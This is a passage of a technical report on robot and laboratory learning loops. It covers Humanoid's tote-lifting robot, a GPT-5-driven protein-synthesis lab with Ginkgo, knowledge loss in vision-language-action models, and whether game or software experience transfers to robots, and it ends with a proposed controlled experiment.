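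Factory conditions can change during several days of practice, so rewards can rise without any learning. In one run by Humanoid, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75 because the task had become easier. Humanoid could tell that practice hadn't helped because it used the original policy for about 10% of the attempts, and the reward on those rose just as much. Process plants could use the same check by alternating between old and new versions, though slow processes would need a long time on each.

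As at ENEOS, a conventional safeguard limits the learned policy. If sensors measure too much force at the robot's wrist, the robot stops and reverses its recent movements. This also ends the attempt, so the policy loses any chance of a reward and learns to avoid excessive force. Humanoid reports that the safeguard activated less and less often during training.

Some of the benefit carried over to other objects. A policy that had practised only with bottles handled 40% more snack cans per hour, but only 13% more small bags. The original demonstrations had included both cans and bags, so neither was entirely new to the policy.

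### How close the robots are to factory reliability

At its measured speed and success rate, the tote-lifting robot would fail about three times an hour. Humanoid's target is a success rate of 99.9%, which at the same speed would mean about one failure every three and a half hours.

The company believes that more robot time will be enough to reach the target. Its evidence is that policies reach 100% success in digital twins of its test stations, and the real robots have followed the same learning curve so far. But the last 1% of failures may come from faults that the twins don't include, such as the badly cut cardboard that caused problems for Physical Intelligence's robot. A direct test would take about 11 hours, enough time for the robot to make 3,000 attempts. If none failed, the failure rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

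Sunrise Robotics, a European start-up, also promotes training in digital twins of customers' workstations. Factories suit this approach because their parts and layout are known in advance. Even so, Humanoid trains on real robots because it is difficult to simulate contact for many different tasks.

All the KinetIQ results come from Humanoid itself and haven't been independently confirmed. Siemens, a customer, reports that a Humanoid robot moved 60 totes an hour in its logistics operations, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded over 90% of the time. At that success rate, up to six moves an hour could fail, and a person or another system would have to handle them. The robot also had to carry the totes, so its speed can't be compared with the speed in the lifting test.

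Humanoid plans to let robots keep learning at customers' sites by treating each time a supervisor intervenes as a sign of failure. This would give the company labels at no extra cost, but a robot lifting 279 totes an hour with 99.9% success would produce only about two failures in an eight-hour shift. Customers would also have to accept a control policy that changes after they have approved it.

### Making proteins with GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

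Laboratories can avoid some of these problems by running many small experiments at once. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used this approach to reduce the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins without growing living cells. Researchers break open bacteria and collect the fluid from inside them, called lysate, which contains the machinery for making proteins. They add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

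Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe each round:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times, and the other wells held reference samples and controls.
2. A program rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out.
3. Machines dispensed the liquids, moved the plates, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured the result.
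4. GPT-5 received the measurements, recorded its interpretation and designed the next plates.

This loop has a much better success check than most robot tasks. The protein glows green, so a machine can calculate how much of it there is from the brightness. Nobody has to reset anything between experiments, because each one uses a new well and only 20 millionths of a litre of liquid.

People still prepared the lysate, DNA and other ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the instructions that controlled the instruments. In the first round, identical mixtures often gave very different results, so staff changed some of the solutions to make dispensing more accurate. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and tested some of the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes.

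| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 relied only on what it already knew |
| 1 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 2 | 64 | Some of the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Internet access, data-analysis tools, more measurements, a paper describing the best previous mixture, and better DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | A new way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

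The six rounds took six months and tested about 29,500 mixtures. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best previous mixture at $698. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

### How much of the saving came from GPT-5

GPT-5 didn't control the amounts of the two most expensive ingredients, lysate and DNA. The machines added the same amount of each to every standard reaction, and both amounts were smaller than in the previous best mixture. Based on the published costs, these reductions alone would have lowered the cost from $698 to about $560 per gram if the yield had stayed the same, which is half of the total saving. However, using less lysate would probably have reduced the yield, and GPT-5's choice of the other ingredients may have compensated for that.

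The large improvement in round 3 is also hard to attribute. GPT-5 gained several tools and the key paper just as people improved the DNA and lysate. The researchers could have separated these effects by testing the old mixtures with the new materials. They also took the $698 figure from the earlier paper instead of making that mixture alongside their own. They didn't run a conventional search program with the same number of plates, so nobody knows how much GPT-5's knowledge of chemistry helped.

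GPT-5 contributed useful ideas. Before it had access to the earlier paper, it proposed several ingredients that were important in that paper's mixture. Only two of its 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars.

The best mixture produced about ten times as much protein in the larger tubes as in the small wells, probably because more oxygen reached the liquid in the tubes. The headline cost therefore applies to tubes, although most of the search took place in wells. Another new mixture cost slightly more, at $430 per gram, but worked much better in the wells. In a test of one mixture on 12 other proteins, six reached levels visible in a standard laboratory test.

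OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the optimisation covered only one protein and one production system, and that people had to improve the procedures and handle materials. The paper hadn't been peer-reviewed when Ginkgo announced it, according to ManufacturingTomorrow, but Ginkgo was already selling the improved mixture, so other laboratories can test it.

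### Which of these systems keep learning

Smith and colleagues report no change to GPT-5's weights. The model read earlier results and used them to choose the next experiments. This counts as learning under Silver and Sutton's broad definition, but a new copy of GPT-5 without those results would be no better at biology than the model was before the experiments.

| System | What changes in response to results | Type of loop |
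|---|---|---|
| ENEOS's valve control | Engineers train and install a new policy | Retrained offline |
| appliedAI's ProcessRLC | The plant model updates at regular intervals | Retrained periodically |
| Evonik's operator dashboard | Operators adjust the plant | Advice, with people closing the loop |
| AGIBOT's 2025 pilot | The robot's policy learns on the line, according to AGIBOT | Continuous during practice |
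| KinetIQ Ascend | The robot's policy updates as new attempts arrive | Continuous during practice |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo's laboratory | GPT-5 chooses different mixtures | Search |

Continuous learning is most advanced where attempts are short and mistakes do little harm, but even there, Humanoid's learning at customers' sites is still only planned. A process plant has good reason to retrain offline, because one bad update could cost more than months of small improvements would save.

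A search can still be very useful, since the improved mixture remains available after the experiments end. Its results could also serve as training data. The project produced almost 150,000 measurements, which Smith and colleagues consider enough to support RL. OpenAI could train a model on them and test whether that model needs fewer plates to find a good mixture for a different protein.

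## Whether digital and physical experience improve one shared model

In the strongest version of "one loop", the same weights are trained on experience from both software work and robots, and each kind of experience makes the model better at the other. Training a language model on a laboratory's measurements would be a small step towards this. Supporting the claim requires evidence that software experience improves the model's work with robots, and vice versa.

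### What robots inherit from the web

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) already depend on digital data. They start as vision-language models, so they can connect the word "mug" with the sight of one before they learn to control a robot.

VLAs that predict movements as tokens can reuse the part of the model that picks the next word. Those that generate continuous movements, such as π0, need a second, smaller network called an *action expert*, which converts the internal features that the vision-language model computes from the images and the instruction into movements.

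In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a network that used the same weights to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It learned mainly by copying recorded examples. Gato showed that one network can hold all these skills, but not that any of them improved another. To test whether training on Atari helped with block stacking, researchers would need to compare Gato with a second network trained the same way without Atari.

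### How robot training can erase earlier knowledge

A new action expert starts with random weights. During training, the program measures the error in a predicted movement and works backwards through the expert to calculate how each weight should change. If this calculation continues into the vision-language model, training also alters features learned from vast amounts of web data to suit an expert that can't yet move a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this can damage the model's knowledge and slow training.

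*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a significant loss of earlier knowledge and proposes stopping the backward calculation between the expert and the larger vision-language model. The expert can then use the larger model's features but can't change them. The larger model still learns about robots by predicting movements as tokens, which is closer to the word prediction it was built for. This adds about 20% to the training computation. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), π0.6 uses this method and keeps its ability to follow language. *LabVLA* (2026) adopts it for laboratory robots because training the larger model directly on movement errors made its features less reliable.

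Insulation can't fix a problem in the data. If every recording with a mug ends with the mug on a hook, a policy can copy the recordings perfectly without using the instruction. When told to put the mug on a plate, it may still hang the mug on the hook. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that its policies still sometimes ignore instructions, probably for this reason.

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) compares VLAs with the vision-language models they started from by testing how much information remains in their internal features. The results suggest a marked drop on tasks that require knowledge. The VLAs also struggled when the right action depended on more than simple visual cues.

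### From video games to robot arms

The best evidence that digital experience helps robots comes from games. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) recorded the screen and every key press and mouse movement while people played. Fourteen people collected 335 hours in a month, whereas DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year.

Choi and colleagues started with InternVL3-1B, a vision-language model with a billion parameters. They first trained it to predict players' key presses and mouse movements, using 259 hours of gameplay from 20 games, and then trained it on robot demonstrations. The baseline was the same model trained on the robot demonstrations but not the games.

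They also tried adding 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube, which doesn't include a record of the player's key presses or mouse movements. A second network inferred these from the frames before and after each moment. For example, if the view swings left, the player probably moved the mouse left.

| Test | No games | Recorded play | Recorded play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated object handling | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
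| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World, simulated object handling | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Real arm, putting a cube in a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

The 11.8-point gain on LIBERO is large, but more than four-fifths of it came from the long tasks, where the baseline was unusually weak. The baseline also learned slowly at first, while the game-trained model improved immediately, so more robot training might have narrowed the gap. On the real arm, the policies differed by only three successes in 30 attempts each, which could be luck.

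The YouTube data helped with navigation but made LIBERO results worse. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, while navigation benefits more from variety. The inferred key presses may also have been very imprecise. *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Shan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the public version of the inference network on six games and found that it matched only 16% of keyboard events in the 50-millisecond windows where something happened. Counting empty windows as correct raised the figure to 70%.

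Shan and colleagues also ran their own transfer experiment with 223 hours of the D2E recordings. They trained InternVLA-A1.5, a model already prepared for robot control, to predict the player's next actions and the next second of video. They then trained a separate policy for each of the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| LIBERO group | Without games | With games |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.4% | 92.6% |
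| Object | 92.0% | 98.8% |
| Goal | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Long | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| All | 85.9% | 90.6% |

Each version made 2,000 attempts, so the overall gain of 4.65 points is too large to be luck in the test attempts. But each version was trained only once, and another training run might give a different result. The success rate rose on 24 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on six. For example, it rose from 28% to 60% on a task that involved putting two mugs on plates, but fell from 84% to 48% on one that involved putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket.

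The two projects found different results on where games help. Most of the LIBERO gain came from long tasks in Choi and colleagues' results, but little of it did in Shan and colleagues'. If models learned a general skill such as planning ahead from games, the long tasks should have benefited clearly in both.

Extra training could explain some of the improvement in either project. In Shan and colleagues' experiment, each game-trained policy processed about three and a half times as many training samples as its baseline. A useful control would train another copy of the policy on the same game videos with the key presses shuffled. If that copy did just as well on robots, the benefit would have come from the video or the extra training rather than the link between actions and their consequences.

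Both projects used recordings of people, so neither shows that a model's own trial and error in software helps a robot. Games are also much closer to robotics than programming is, because a player watches a changing scene and reacts several times a second. GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on far more than games, did better on the RoboDojo tasks than robot policies such as π0.5, which scored 6.9% in Qin and colleagues' comparison. Some of its digital training evidently helps with robots, but the comparison can't show whether programming practice contributed.

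### A four-legged robot and eight minutes of data

General Intuition, a New York start-up, wants to use game data on a much larger scale. Its sister company, Medal, lets players share clips of their games. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) explains that the clips record which buttons the player pressed and when, so General Intuition doesn't have to infer the actions from video.

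General Intuition trains a world model and an action model, its name for a policy. According to i-SCOOP's *general intuition bets billions that video games can teach ai to act*, the action model is the product and is trained inside the world model. In GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, the company describes its goal as a single model for many kinds of bodies and environments, virtual and physical.

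In its best-known demonstration, one base model played a game similar to Fortnite for more than 100 hours and then controlled a four-legged robot after further training on eight minutes of robot data (Blasting News, *General Intuition*, 2026). Scott, in *Robots Got a Base Model and a Ticker Symbol*, adds that the robot used only a front camera and moved through a room with people walking by and objects it hadn't seen before.

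Eight minutes is very little data, but none of these accounts gives a success rate or a baseline. The results need to be compared with those of a model of the same size, trained on ordinary images and video and given the same eight minutes of robot data. Blasting News notes that the results come from internal tests, with no independent benchmark.

Steering a robot through a room also resembles moving a character through a game. If the robot's own software controls its legs, the model only has to choose a speed and direction. Choi and colleagues also found that extra game data helped with navigation. Neither result suggests that games would be as useful for folding shirts. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, a report on a talk by the company's Vincent Mitchell, describes handling objects as still difficult for robots.

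Outside tests may become possible soon. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the company had begun making its models available by late September, when it raised the $220 million. ETN says access is limited to selected partners in games, simulation and robotics. Chief executive Pim de Witte told followers that leading robotics and world models train on less than 1% of the action data available to his company. That may be a commercial advantage, but his claim is about the amount of data, not how much of it transfers.

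### Whether robots can teach software

There is much less evidence that physical experience improves digital skills. Choi et al. and Shan et al. trained models on games and then measured their performance on robots. Neither study tested whether training on robots first makes a model better at games, programming or reasoning.

The studies of forgetting come closest to testing this, because they examine how robot training affects a vision-language model. They report that the model loses abilities or, if it is insulated from movement errors during training, keeps them. *LabVLA* reports worse recognition of rare instruments when movement errors are used to update the vision-language model. None of these results shows that robot experience improves a model's software skills, reasoning or understanding of space.

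Physical experience could plausibly improve a shared model at some skills. A robot that has pushed thousands of objects has recorded how each one looked before and after the push. Those records might help the model judge distances or predict whether a stack will fall, and might also help a coding agent write control software. They seem less likely to help it fix an online shop's tax calculation.

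Sharing weights could still be useful without any transfer. In Wang's kitchen experiment, for example, the coding agent could interpret images of the top shelf, but it could pass what it saw to the robot only through code. A single model that both wrote code and controlled the robot wouldn't have had this problem.

### Why one training batch rarely suits both

A coding agent and a robot act at very different speeds. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, the robot makes 20 small movements a second. The policy plans 50 movements at a time, and the robot carries out eight of them, which takes 0.4 seconds, before it takes a new observation. A coding agent may run one command and wait a minute for the tests to finish. In ten minutes, the agent might take 60 actions and the robot 12,000. A large model that thinks for several seconds before each action can't catch a slipping mug, so a shared model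 probably still needs a fast part for movement.

Rewards also differ between domains. A coding attempt may earn 1 or 0, while RECAP subtracts a little for every step and a lot for failure. Engineers can rescale the rewards, as GRPO does within each group, but they still have to decide how much each domain should count. That choice is partly arbitrary even within robot training. Shan and colleagues, for example, train robot policies on a sum of errors that weights movement ten times as heavily as language or video.

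Unequal amounts of data make this harder. Suppose a company runs 2,000 coding environments that each complete an attempt every ten minutes, and ten robots that each complete one every two minutes. In an hour, it collects 12,000 coding attempts and 300 robot attempts. A random batch of 1,024 of these attempts contains, on average, 999 from coding and 25 from robots.

Now consider one weight in the shared network. Suppose an average coding attempt would raise it by 1 unit, while an average robot attempt would lower it by 3. The batch changes the weight by:

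(999 × 1 − 25 × 3) ÷ 1,024 = +0.90

The weight rises, which makes the model worse at controlling the robot, even though each robot attempt has three times the effect of a coding attempt. With 512 attempts of each kind, the weight would fall by 1.00, which would make the model worse at coding. Changing the mix therefore only changes which skill gets worse. But if both kinds of attempt raised the weight, any mix would improve both skills. Real networks have billions of weights, and engineers can find out which effect dominates only by training and testing.

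Equal shares also use up robot data quickly. To use each of the 12,000 coding attempts once, the program would have to use each robot attempt 40 times, and by then many of the robot attempts would be out of date. Outdated data matters less for RECAP than for GRPO, so the two domains may need different training methods as well as different amounts of data.

Training on one domain after the other avoids mixed batches but increases the risk of forgetting, because the second stage includes no data from the first domain. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping some of the earlier data in the second stage. They can also freeze the shared weights and train a separate part for each domain, as RL Token does for different robot tasks, but then training on one domain can't improve performance in the other.

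### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could start with four copies of the same model and give each the same amount of computation, divided as follows:

| Copy | Software RL | Robot RL | Ordinary text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Software | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| Robot | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 50 |

All four copies would then attempt unfamiliar programming problems and unfamiliar robot tasks. Comparing "Both" with "Robot" on the robot tasks would show whether software practice helps robots, and comparing "Both" with "Software" on the programming problems would show whether robot practice helps with software. The ordinary data keeps total computation equal across the copies, which the game experiments did not do. Every copy gets at least 50 units of ordinary data to limit forgetting.

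Suppose "Robot" succeeds on 80% of the robot tasks and "Both" on 85%, while "Software" solves 70% of the programming problems and "Both" solves 68%. Software practice would then have improved performance on the robot tasks, but robot practice would have made programming slightly worse. A project that reported only the robot results would miss the decline in programming.

By the formula used earlier for comparing policies, detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 85% would take about 900 trials of each copy. At two minutes a trial, a fleet of 96 robots could test all four copies in about an hour and a quarter. Training the copies would be much more expensive than testing them, especially as researchers would have to repeat the training several times to measure how much the results vary between runs.

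A fifth copy, trained with 200 units of software RL and 50 of ordinary data, would show whether robot practice improves a model's programming as much as the same computation spent on more programming practice. If robot practice helps a little but more programming practice helps a lot, a company that only wanted better software would have no reason to buy robots.
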